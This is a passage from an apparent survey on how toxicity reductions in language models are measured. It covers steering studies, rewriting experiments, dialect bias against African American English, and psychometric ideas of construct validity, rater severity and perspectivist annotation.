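In a larger human study of activation steering, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They calculated the steering vectors from average activations for labelled Reddit comments and applied them at eight strengths, including zero. They had 190 people rate how strongly each text expressed each of the six emotions, from 0 to 7, and compared the ratings with an emotion classifier's scores.

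The ratings and the classifier's scores mostly rose together with steering strength. Their correlation was above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, but 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise, with a mean of 0.78. The high correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because Diallo and colleagues calculated each one from eight pairs of averages, one for each strength. Two measures that both rise with strength will correlate highly even if they often disagree about individual texts. The result supports using a classifier to compare steering strengths, but not to decide whether a particular text is angry.

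The raters also noticed side effects that the classifier missed. When the researchers steered the model towards disgust, the raters perceived more anger as well, while the classifier's scores for non-target emotions mostly stayed level or fell. Steering towards anger raised the raters' average for anger from 0.91 to 3.10, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score climbed above 0.5. Someone looking only at the classifier's anger score would have concluded that the steering had barely worked.

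A detoxification study that reports a single toxicity score could make similar mistakes. Readers might find the steered text colder or more condescending, and the score would not show it.

Stronger steering also made the text harder to understand. Comprehensibility ratings from both the human raters and an automatic judge began to fall at moderate strengths. As with AurA, people noticed a drawback as well as the intended effect.

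### Removing the swear word or rewriting the sentence

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) provides some evidence on whether readers see an improvement when an intervention removes a swear word but leaves the insult, although the study used prompts and not an internal intervention. A chat model rewrote 60 harmful English sentences in two ways. For the guided version, it received a list of the harmful words and an instruction to change only those. For the unguided version, it could rewrite the whole sentence. Then 31 people compared the two versions of every sentence without knowing which was which.

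One of the sentences was "You're a fucking waste of space." The guided version was "You're a waste of space", and the unguided one was "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." Twenty-five people preferred the unguided version and four preferred the guided one, which removed the swear word but kept the insult.

Broader rewriting can also change a sentence's meaning too much. One sentence called someone a liar and a fraud, and the unguided rewrite replaced the accusation with a proposal to clear up a misunderstanding. The guided rewrite still accused the person of dishonesty, but in milder words. Twenty-three people preferred the guided rewrite, and eight preferred the unguided one.

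The unguided version got the most votes for 39 sentences and the guided version for 15, with no clear winner for the other six. People who chose the unguided version most often said the guided one was still too harmful, while those who chose the guided version most often objected to unnecessary changes in the unguided one.

Park also ranked rewrites automatically with a common kind of combined score,

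$$Q = \lambda\,\Delta T + (1-\lambda)\,S$$

where $\Delta T$ is the fall in the Perspective score, *S* is a measure of how similar the rewrite is to the original, and *λ* is the weight given to toxicity. For the 30 sentences in this analysis, taken from HateXplain, the average fall in toxicity was 0.42 for guided and 0.53 for unguided rewrites. The average similarity was 0.91 and 0.86. With a *λ* of 0.2, the averages give the guided version 0.81 and the unguided one 0.79. With a *λ* of 0.6, they give 0.62 and 0.66, so the order is reversed.

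In sentence-by-sentence comparisons, the guided version won 87% of the time when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity counted, so the weight a researcher gives each measure largely determines which method wins. Perspective's toxicity scores fell more for the broader rewrites, which matches the direction of the readers' judgments.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, also judged all 60 pairs and, like people, chose the unguided version more often overall. But their choices didn't reproduce a pattern in the human votes. Among the 30 sentences that Park had classed as milder, people preferred the unguided version for 26 and the guided one for only one. Among the 30 stronger sentences, they preferred the unguided version for 13 and the guided one for 14. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict on 67% of the sentences for which both had a clear preference, hardly more than expected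 by chance given that both usually chose the same method. The sample is small and newer models might do better, but agreement on which method is better overall doesn't guarantee agreement on individual texts.

### Toxicity after prompts in African American English

All the human results so far come from prompts chosen without regard to dialect. Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in African American English (AAE) and in white-aligned English to prompt the original model and the one trained on strictly filtered text. They did not test PPLM this way. The automatic figures in the table are toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations, and the human figures are average ratings of 100 continuations per cell, with standard errors in brackets.

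| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Automatic | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Original | Human | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Filtered | Automatic | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Filtered | Human | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

The classifier scored the original model's output as more toxic after prompts in African American English than after prompts in the other dialect. Filtering reduced the gap from 13 to 8 percentage points, but the ratio between the two scores rose from 1.2 to 1.6. The raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects, which Welbl and colleagues take as a sign of the limits of automatic evaluation.

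The classifier may well be biased against AAE, as classifiers often are, but this comparison cannot establish that. With 25 independent continuations per prompt, toxicity probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to rates of about 5.0% and 3.5% for single continuations. The real rates are probably higher, because prompts differ in how much toxicity they provoke, but a 13-point gap in toxicity probability can come from a gap of only one or two points in the rates for single continuations.

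The human study was too small to detect a gap of that size. For the original model, the average ratings for AAE and white-aligned prompts differ by 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.045, so the results are compatible with ratings for AAE prompts being anywhere from 0.08 lower to 0.10 higher. Even the apparent improvement for AAE prompts, from 0.11 to 0.02, is slightly less than twice its standard error.

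The raters also had no information about dialect. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may not have known that African Americans reclaim certain slurs. They argue that a language model shouldn't use such words because it has no identity, though they accept that this won't be right for every application. An AAE speaker who wants help with a story or a song may disagree.

### What the models lose

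A less toxic model can still serve some people worse. Welbl and colleagues tested how well their models predicted 10,000 tweets each in African American English (AAE) and white-aligned English. The original model already did worse on AAE, with a perplexity of about 250 compared with about 120, probably because only 0.07% of its training documents were in AAE. Filtering made prediction worse for both dialects, but more so for AAE. Prediction also worsened more for sentences about actresses and ethnic minorities.

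This result concerns a model trained from scratch on filtered text. Xu and colleagues instead tested four ways of detoxifying an existing model, GPT-2 Medium. Two are internal interventions. PPLM changes the model's activations, and DAPT changes its weights by training it further on comments labelled non-toxic. The other two are output filtering and GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model.

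Xu and colleagues paired tweets in African American English (AAE) with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so that content could not explain differences between the dialects. They also collected 1,000 tweets that mentioned minorities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim", and used Perspective to exclude toxic tweets from all three sets. The detoxification methods DAPT, PPLM and GeDi all raised perplexity more on AAE and on tweets mentioning minorities than on white-aligned English. With PPLM, perplexity rose to 2.1 times its original level on white-aligned tweets and to 4.3 times on tweets mentioning minorities.

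Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between dialects. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. At the strongest reported setting of GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. That is an extreme setting of a method that works on the output, but the gap grew with the strength of every method tested for perplexity.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations, because perplexity doesn't show what a user would notice. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. Three people compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2 and judged which was less toxic, more fluent, and closer to the prompt in topic and style. The detoxified models were less toxic, but their writing was worse, and it declined more after AAE prompts. The difference between dialects was largest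 for topic. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in AAE.

In one example, the prompt describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the white-aligned version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear", which is at least grammatical and roughly on topic. It continued the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". A classifier would rate that continuation as non-toxic even though it would be useless to an AAE speaker.

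The crowdworkers' attitudes to AAE are unlikely to explain the result. If they had disliked the dialect, they would presumably have preferred models that switched to standard English.

Xu and colleagues note that AAE speakers might have to write in standard English for a detoxified model to work properly. They also mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam. These harms can occur even if every rater agrees that the output has become less toxic.

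### Why minority dialects and topics suffer more

Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the training comments, where toxic labels are associated with AAE and the names of minorities. DAPT trains the model only on texts labelled non-toxic, so the model unlearns AAE as well as insults. The probe in PPLM learns the same association, so it pushes the hidden state away from AAE.

In support, Xu and colleagues point out that the problem appeared with different methods, so a flaw in one technique is unlikely to be the cause. However, all the methods used the same labelled comments, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of changing the model in any way. GPT-2's training data contained little AAE, and any change to a model might do the most damage to the kinds of text it was trained on least. Xu and colleagues also attribute part of the general loss of quality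 to training on comments but testing on tweets.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could use the same method, at the same strength, to make the model avoid a topic unrelated to dialect, such as sport. If performance on AAE fell just as much, the labels would not be the main cause. They could also repeat the detoxification with labels from people who know the dialect. If the labels are the cause, the gap should shrink.

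The explanation matters especially for internal interventions. If the labels cause the problem, better examples would give a better toxic direction, and the steering method could stay the same. But if the model's handling of rare dialects is easily degraded, strong steering would harm it even with a perfect toxic direction.

### Dialect in newer models

The dialect tests by Welbl, Xu and their colleagues date from 2021 and used models that were small even then. Recent papers on steering seldom include such a test. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, October 2026) is unusually open about this omission. It compares adding a single vector to every hidden state with a method that pushes different tokens in different directions. At high strength, the single vector removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity in two small models according to one classifier, and the best version of the other method removed more.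 Two other classifiers also showed this further reduction in one model, but only one of them showed it in the other model.

Makarov warns that lower scores don't guarantee less harmful text, and that detoxification can make a model worse at harmless text by and about marginalised groups. The study did not measure this for its own methods.

A test on a current model would need to measure how it responds to AAE both before and after detoxification. The six chat models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tended to prefer standard English even without detoxification. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". If a detoxified model answers an AAE prompt in standard English, the original model may have done so too.

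The same study provides a tool for this. Its researchers collected 17,479 AAE tweets with translations into standard English. At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for the standard English versions from the average for the AAE versions, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a dialect direction pointing towards AAE. Adding a multiple of this direction in a few selected layers made the models continue AAE in AAE more often, with little loss of fluency in standard English. According to the study, this worked about twice as well as the best alternative and required no retraining.

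That is an internal intervention tested on AAE, but its purpose was not to reduce toxicity. Still, it suggests a simple check for detoxification. If *W* is a toxic direction and *d* is the dialect direction in the same layer, subtracting *αW* moves the hidden state along *d* by

$$-\alpha\,(W\cdot d)$$

Suppose *d* is (0, 1), *W* is (2, 0.5) and *α* is 0.5. The subtraction then moves the hidden state by (−1, −0.25), so it pushes the model 0.25 towards standard English, as well as having any effect on toxicity. If $W\cdot d$ is close to zero, the intervention does not directly push against the dialect at that layer, though later layers could still respond differently to the two dialects. Researchers could calculate this product before generating any text, but they would still need AAE speakers to judge the output, because a small push in the hidden state may have a large effect on the text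 or no visible effect.

### Averaged raters

The human studies mostly averaged their raters' scores or merged their votes. Welbl and colleagues averaged at least three ratings per text, and mention that one could instead count a text as toxic if any rater objects. This choice can change the result. Suppose all three raters object to every text a model produces before an intervention, and only one objects to each text afterward. The average would fall by two-thirds, but the share of texts that at least one rater objects to would stay the same.

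The reported percentages and significance test for AurA use a single verdict per pair, so Suau and colleagues must have merged the five raters' answers. They don't report how often the five agreed, so a verdict of "less toxic" could reflect the opinion of all five or of a bare majority.

All the votes in the rewriting study are available, and they are more divided than the per-sentence results. The guided version won 25% of the sentences but received 32% of the votes. The unguided version won 65% of the sentences with 53% of the votes, and the other 15% of votes were for no clear difference. Choosing a winner for each sentence made the preference for unguided rewriting look stronger than it was.

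Averages can also be very consistent when individuals are not. Diallo and colleagues report a reliability of 0.33 for a single rater's judgments of anger and 0.79 for the average of ten raters. A standard formula in psychometrics connects the two kinds of figure. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With an *r* of 0.33 and ten raters, this gives 0.83, close to the reported value. With 50 raters it would be 0.96, even though individual raters would agree no more than before. A high reliability of this kind means that another group of ten similar people would probably produce similar averages, but a given reader may still perceive the text differently.

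Screening participants can also make raters look more alike. To join the emotion study, people had to identify the main emotion correctly in at least three of five test passages. This excludes careless participants, but also people who understand the passages differently. Xu and colleagues removed disagreement earlier, when they prepared the data for detoxification. They discarded comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, so those comments had no influence on what the models learned to avoid.

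None of these studies breaks down its main results by rater group. Raters judged the two texts equally toxic in half of AurA's pairs and the original less toxic in 14%. The published figures don't show whether those raters were spread across the pool or mostly belonged to one group.

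## Testing the score as a measure of toxicity

No instrument gives the true toxicity of a text, so researchers can't check a toxicity score against a known correct value and need other kinds of evidence. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure intelligence and anxiety, and much of their method also applies to toxicity scores.

Toxicity is what psychologists call a construct, a quality that can be defined but not directly observed. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained that researchers have to investigate construct validity whenever no single criterion is fully adequate. Raters' labels are the obvious criterion for toxicity, but they vary with the raters and the instructions raters receive.

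Cronbach and Meehl give an example that resembles detoxification. Suppose pupils score higher on an intelligence test after coaching. The test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if they also do better at school, but it is a poor measure if they have only become better at taking the test. Similarly, a fall in a toxicity score after an intervention is informative only if other things that depend on toxicity also change.

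The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose account of validity became dominant, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. On his view, Perspective's score could work well for choosing which comments a moderator should read first and still be a poor measure of whether steering has made a model less toxic.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computing. Its example of systematic error is the heights that people report on dating websites. Both men and women exaggerate, men more often and by more, so averaging more reports does not remove the error. Likewise, scoring thousands of continuations averages out random error, but not an error that the classifier makes whenever the text is in a particular dialect.

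Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate four levels of measurement in *Position*. For toxicity, these are the everyday idea of harmful language, Jigsaw's explicit definition, the instruments (instructions, raters, classifier and threshold), and the resulting scores. Users and affected communities need no technical knowledge to debate whether friendly swearing should count as toxic, because that dispute is about the definition. A dispute over whether a classifier follows the definition is about the instrument. A researcher who simply picks a classifier settles both questions without discussing them.

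### Coverage, prediction and consequences

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises content validity as the requirement that a measure capture all relevant aspects of the construct. This is hard to check for toxicity. Perspective also scores text for threats, insults, identity attacks, profanity and severe toxicity, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw defines each in only one sentence. Jigsaw doesn't explain how these attributes relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete.

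Researchers can still check whether an intervention affects more than one kind of toxicity. Suau and colleagues measured how well models predicted different categories of Jigsaw comments before and after AurA, their method of damping neurons. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose by 75% on threats, 94% on obscene comments, 96% on insults and 99% on identity hate, but by only about 12% on Wikipedia text. These results suggest that AurA didn't just make obscenities less likely, although a comment can belong to several categories, and some of the threats and insults presumably contained obscenities too.

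If the score measures toxicity, it should also respond to changes that affect toxicity. Suau and colleagues put various instructions before the prompts for Falcon-7B-instruct. The toxicity probability was 38.5% without an instruction, 68.4% with an instruction not to say anything nice, and 25.9% with an instruction to be thoughtful, respectful and cordial. One would expect these results from a measure of toxicity, but a program that counted swear words might well produce them too, since a model told not to say anything nice probably swears more.

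A score has predictive validity if it predicts something observable. Jigsaw's definition implies that toxic comments will make people leave the discussion, and the evidence for this is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper trees of replies than non-toxic ones. For a chatbot, researchers could randomly assign users to the original or the detoxified model and count how often they end the conversation or report an answer. None of the detoxification studies described above did this.

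Successful predictions can make a measure more trustworthy than the judgments it was built on. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first accepted it because it roughly agreed with what felt hot, but it gave more regular results than touch, such as stable melting points, and physicists developed a theory that explained why. People now trust a thermometer over touch. A toxicity classifier is also more consistent than a human rater, since the same version gives a text the same score every time. But it has no comparable record of predictions or theory behind it, so when it disagrees with readers, there is little reason to believe the classifier.

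Evidence about consequences concerns what happens when people use the score. When developers filter training data with a classifier that scores African American English (AAE) too high, their models get worse at AAE. This counts against the score's validity because the harm comes from a measurement error. If a developer deliberately bans all slurs, including reclaimed ones, some users will be harmed even if the classifier detects slurs perfectly. That harm doesn't count against the score's validity because it comes from the developer's decision.

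### Two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with measures of the same trait obtained by a different method, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits.

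In the invented example below, people and a classifier each score the same texts for toxicity and for profanity.

| | Human toxicity | Human profanity | Classifier toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human profanity | 0.40 | | |
| Classifier toxicity | 0.55 | 0.50 | |
| Classifier profanity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The classifier's toxicity score correlates at 0.55 with the human toxicity ratings, which is some evidence of convergent validity. But it correlates at 0.85 with the classifier's profanity score. Campbell and Fiske require a measure to correlate more strongly with another method's measure of the same trait than with the same method's measure of a different trait, so the toxicity score fails on discriminant validity. Some correlation is legitimate because toxicity and profanity are related, but the correlation in the human ratings is only 0.40.

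Noise in the human ratings explains part of the gap. The standard correction for this noise divides a correlation by the square root of the noisy measure's reliability. If the average human toxicity rating has a reliability of 0.6, the correlation of 0.55 rises to 0.55/√0.6, or 0.71, still well below 0.85.

Measures often fail this test. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may have given higher ratings on everything to classmates they liked. Similarly, two scores from one classifier may correlate because they share a network, training comments and raters.

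The correlation between the classifier's toxicity score and human profanity ratings helps to separate these explanations, because the two measures differ in both trait and method. In the table it is 0.50, slightly lower than the score's correlation of 0.55 with human toxicity ratings. If it were 0.65, the score would be a better measure of how much swearing people saw than of how toxic they found the text.

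*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) provides a real example of this kind of failure. Its measure of hate speech, based on human ratings, correlated at 0.66 with Jigsaw's toxicity score but only 0.42 with Jigsaw's identity attack score, though an identity attack is by definition closer to hate speech. One possible reason is that the researchers deliberately included many supportive comments about minorities, and the groups' names may have raised the identity attack score.

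To evaluate an intervention, researchers would need the same table for changes in the scores. For each prompt, they would calculate how much each of the four measures changed after the intervention, then correlate those changes. If the intervention only removed swear words and readers found the texts just as hostile, the change in the classifier's toxicity score would correlate with the change in human profanity ratings but not with the change in human toxicity ratings.

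A few outputs suggest that AurA does more than remove swear words. When instructed not to say anything nice, Falcon-7B-instruct completed "Giraffes are" with "ugly", "stupid" and "overrated", which are insults but not swear words. With AurA, it wrote that giraffes are large, hoofed mammals. These are selected examples, however, and the insults are about an animal rather than a person.

### When two classifiers agree

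Researchers who have no human ratings often point out that a second classifier agrees with the first. Suau and colleagues compared Perspective with seven other classifiers, including the RoBERTa classifier they used for AurA, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two classifiers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each flags a text. Kappa between the RoBERTa classifier and Perspective was 0.66. RoBERTa flagged 41.2% of the texts and Perspective flagged 55.7%, so $p_e$ is 0.49 and the two must have agreed on about 83% of texts.

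Two classifiers that flag different shares of texts cannot agree perfectly, so the table also gives the highest kappa that these shares allow.

| Labels used in training | Texts flagged | Kappa with Perspective | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, 2018 to 2020 (RoBERTa) | 41.2% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| OLID, tweets labelled for offensive language | 75.6% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Davidson and colleagues, tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language | 37.5% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
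| Founta and colleagues, tweets labelled as abusive or hateful | 6.0% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The other three classifiers had kappas of 0.12 to 0.15. Agreement is low partly because the classifiers use different thresholds. The last classifier in the table, for example, flags so few texts that its kappa could not have exceeded 0.10. Another reason is that several of these classifiers were trained to detect hate speech instead of toxicity.

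The RoBERTa classifier is close to its maximum. From these figures, it must have flagged only about 3% of the texts that Perspective did not flag, so it behaves almost like Perspective with a higher threshold. This is unsurprising because both were trained on Jigsaw's labels.

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as the agreement between very similar methods and validity as the agreement between very different ones. By that standard, the 0.66 is mostly evidence of reliability. Hartmann and colleagues similarly argue that agreement with a benchmark labeled under Jigsaw's annotation scheme shows that a classifier follows the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity.

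A simple model shows how much a shared error can inflate agreement. Suppose each classifier's score is the sum of three independent parts,

$$S_1 = T + B + e_1, \qquad S_2 = T + B + e_2$$

where *T* is toxicity, *B* is an error that both learned from the same labels, such as an overreaction to swearing, and each *e* is an error of that classifier alone. If *T* accounts for 30% of the variance in each score, *B* for 50% and *e* for 20%, the scores correlate at 0.80. But each correlates with toxicity at only √0.3, or 0.55. An intervention that removed nothing but the swearing would lower both.

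The agreement still helps rule out quirks of a single classifier, such as a word that only Perspective misjudges. A classifier trained on different texts labeled by different people gives better evidence about toxicity itself. The OLID classifier's 0.47, out of a possible 0.58, may therefore be more reassuring than the 0.66, although its labels could share some of the same errors.

### Equal scores for equally toxic texts

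Comparing scores before and after an intervention is fair only with measurement invariance, meaning that equally toxic texts get the same scores in both conditions. If *S* is the score, *T* the true toxicity and *G* the group or condition a text comes from, invariance requires that

$$P(S\le s\mid T=t,\ G=g) = P(S\le s\mid T=t)$$

for every score *s*, every level of toxicity *t* and every group *g*. Once we know how toxic a text is, learning that it is in AAE, or that a steered model wrote it, should not change our expectations about its score. The whole distribution has to match, because two groups with the same average could still differ in how many texts exceed a threshold.

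Nobody can observe *T*, so a test has to use human ratings instead. Researchers could generate texts with the original and the modified model, using matched prompts in AAE and in standard English. They would then sample texts from the full range of classifier scores, including texts the classifier did not flag. Raters would see the texts in random order, without knowing the scores or which model wrote each text, and every rater would judge texts from both models.

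The researchers could then fit the equation

$$S = a + bH + cA + dD + eAD + \text{error}$$

where *H* is the average human rating, *A* is 1 for texts written after the intervention, and *D* is 1 for texts in AAE. With invariance, *c*, *d* and *e* should be close to zero. Suppose the average score fell by 0.20 and *c* is −0.12, with *d* and *e* at zero. Then 0.12 of the fall is present even between texts that people rated equally toxic, and only 0.08 goes with a change in the ratings.

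If the ratings are noisy, an accurate classifier can fail this test. Suppose the intervention lowers toxicity by 0.20 on average and the score measures toxicity exactly. Some texts will be rated too high or too low by chance. Among texts with the same rating, those from the detoxified model will be less toxic on average, because its texts are less toxic overall and more of its high ratings are due to chance. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 within each condition, *c* will be −0.20 × (1 − 0.6), or −0.08, even though the classifier is accurate. With a reliability of 0.9, it would be −0.02. Each text therefore needs many raters, or the researchers need a model that accounts for noise.

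Blinded raters can still see that a text is in AAE, and may recognise a detoxified model by its bland style. If they dislike the dialect as much as the classifier's original raters did, their ratings will be wrong in the same direction as the scores, and *d* will be close to zero. At least some raters therefore need to know the dialect well.

### Separating texts from raters

Raters differ in strictness, so a text's average rating depends partly on who happened to read it. The many-facet Rasch model, which psychometricians developed for tasks where several judges mark the same work, estimates both at once. Kennedy and colleagues write it as

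$$\log\left[\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}}\right] = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that rater *j*, answering question *i* about comment *n*, chooses answer *k* instead of the next milder one. On the right side, $\theta_n$ is the comment's level, $\delta_i$ is how extreme a comment must be to receive high ratings on that question, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move from one answer to the next.

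A rater with a high "severity" $\alpha_j$ rarely gives high hate speech ratings, just as a severe examiner rarely gives high marks. In everyday terms, this rater is lenient about hate speech.

This example uses a single yes-or-no question, with $\delta$ and $\tau$ set to zero. Comment A has a level of 1, and comment B is milder, with a level of −1. A strict rater has an $\alpha$ of −1, and a lenient rater has an $\alpha$ of 2.

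| | Strict rater says "toxic" | Lenient rater says "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 88% | 27% |
| Comment B | 50% | 5% |

If only lenient raters read A and only strict ones read B, 27% will object to A and 50% to B, so B will look worse even though it is milder. The same could happen if different people rated a model's output before and after an intervention. The Rasch model can correct for this if enough of the comments are rated by more than one rater to estimate how strict each rater is.

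Kennedy and colleagues designed their study around such overlaps. In 2019, 11,143 crowd-workers in the United States rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each worker read 20 of these and six reference comments chosen to cover the whole scale, from calls for genocide to support for a minority. For each comment, they answered ten questions about qualities such as disrespect, insults and violence. Four workers read each ordinary comment, and the shared comments linked all the workers into one network.

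The resulting hate speech scores had a reliability of 94%, and so did the estimates of the workers' severity. Workers therefore differed consistently in severity, and the study could measure those differences well. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters don't have to give the same answers. Two raters with very different severities *should* answer differently, and a dataset with low agreement can still produce precise scores. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because raters can agree on a biased judgment.

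High reliability doesn't show that the scores measure toxicity or that one number per comment is enough. In the model, strictness is the only lasting difference between raters, and any other disagreement is treated as chance. Kennedy and colleagues also used the model's statistics to remove workers who seemed to give poor-quality labels. Like other screening, this may have excluded people with unusual values.

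The assumption seems not to hold for Bazaid and Zubiaga's three Egyptian annotators. They were almost equally strict, but error doesn't seem to explain how often they disagreed about which comments were sexist. If annotators rank the comments differently, a single level for each comment cannot represent all their judgments.

### Whether toxicity is one attribute

Using a model to assign each text a level of toxicity seems to presuppose that texts have one. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They also argue, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, that models of hidden attributes make consistent sense only if those attributes are real.

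Their definition suggests an experiment in which writers make a set of texts more or less hostile without changing the swear words, and researchers check whether the score rises and falls with the hostility. If it does, hostility is one cause of the score. But the definition does not require hostility to be the only cause, so a score could be valid in this sense and still fall because a model has stopped swearing.

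Hartmann and colleagues argue that toxicity is a relation between a text and a reader. They point out that the same toxic content can repel some readers and engage others, depending on the readers' relationship to it. On this view, Jigsaw's definition is wrong to treat toxicity as a property of the text.

The difference matters when people disagree for stable reasons. Suppose most believers find a joke about their religion degrading, most other people find it harmless, and everyone would give the same answer next week. Someone who thinks toxicity is a single real attribute of the text could argue that believers notice a contemptuous allusion that others miss, or that both groups see the same contempt but have different thresholds for calling it toxic. Better-informed raters would help in the first case, and a Rasch model would help in the second. In both cases, the joke would still have one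 level of toxicity.

If neither explanation works, a realist may conclude that "toxicity" covers several attributes, such as contempt and irreverence, that people weigh differently. Each attribute could have its own valid measure, but a single toxicity score would mix them in proportions that depend on who supplied the labels. On the relational view, both groups are right about the joke, because it is toxic to most believers and not to most others. Collecting more labels would therefore not show that either group is wrong.

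Labels can still be wrong on the relational view, because a rater can misread a comment or click the wrong button. A prediction about how believers will react can also be false. The view can also be compatible with realism. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but harmless to people in ordinary amounts. Its toxicity depends on who eats it, but that toxicity is real and has measurable effects. If toxic language works like this, Borsboom and colleagues' requirement could still be met, but toxicity would be an attribute of a text paired with a reader.

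A classifier that receives only the text cannot measure such an attribute. Kennedy and colleagues' classifier comes a little closer because it also receives the rater's severity, so it can predict how a stricter or more lenient person would answer. But it can't represent someone who is strict about blasphemy and relaxed about swearing.

Statistics alone may not settle how many attributes there are. Researchers often look for a common factor behind several measures, but that factor may not be the one they wanted to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a dominant factor in language models' benchmark results appeared to reflect model size rather than any particular ability. Similarly, a factor shared by several toxicity classifiers could reflect swearing rather than toxicity.

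The dispute is also partly about values. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. People who disagree about whether toxicity includes friendly swearing can likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Jacobs and Wallach want people to discuss such disagreements openly, because treating them as a choice between formulas shuts out people without technical training.

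### Validation in current benchmarks

Few evaluations of language models come with this much evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

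Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or writing code, and alignment accounts for only 8.1% of them, so the percentages may not hold for toxicity benchmarks. Toxicity is probably harder to validate than code, which can be tested by running it. Bean and colleagues single out alignment as an area with many contested definitions, and give "harmlessness" as an example.

They recommend measuring the parts of a composite phenomenon separately, which for toxicity would mean reporting insults, threats and profanity alongside the total. They also recommend controlling for anything else that affects the result, as the comparison of toxicity with profanity does.

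The review's own judgments also varied between reviewers. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, slightly above the 0.42 that *ToxiREX* reports for toxicity labels.

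## Measuring the change for different groups of readers

A researcher who checks a toxicity score against human ratings must decide whose ratings to use and whether to merge them. Merging can hide the fact that an intervention made things worse for one group. In the invented case, the pooled objection rate fell from 52% to 22% even though group B objected more often than before. Researchers who follow perspectivism try to avoid this by keeping annotators' differing judgments as data.

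### Weak and strong perspectivism

The programme's founding text, *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2023), distinguishes two forms of perspectivism. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect labels from many people but reduce them to one label per text, for instance with a vote that gives reliable raters more weight. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels while they train and test the classifier.

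Even the weak form requires more than the usual majority vote. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no question, so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. If raters answered by tossing coins, 12 of them would split 10 to 2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, while three would be unanimous 25% of the time. One method of this form discards every text without a significant majority, which makes the remaining labels reliable but removes the texts on which readers differ most.

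A researcher can't use low agreement alone to choose a form. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of only 0.25 among pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides, which is lower than most figures for toxicity. But the course of the disease can later show that a pathologist was wrong, while no comparable evidence settles a dispute about whether a joke is toxic.

According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), weak perspectivists assume that a correct answer exists, while strong perspectivists hold that several answers can be valid. This distinction is about belief, whereas the original definition concerns only what researchers do with the labels. The difference matters because a platform can accept that several answers are valid and still reduce them to one, since it must either remove a comment or leave it up.

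### Predicting the spread of labels

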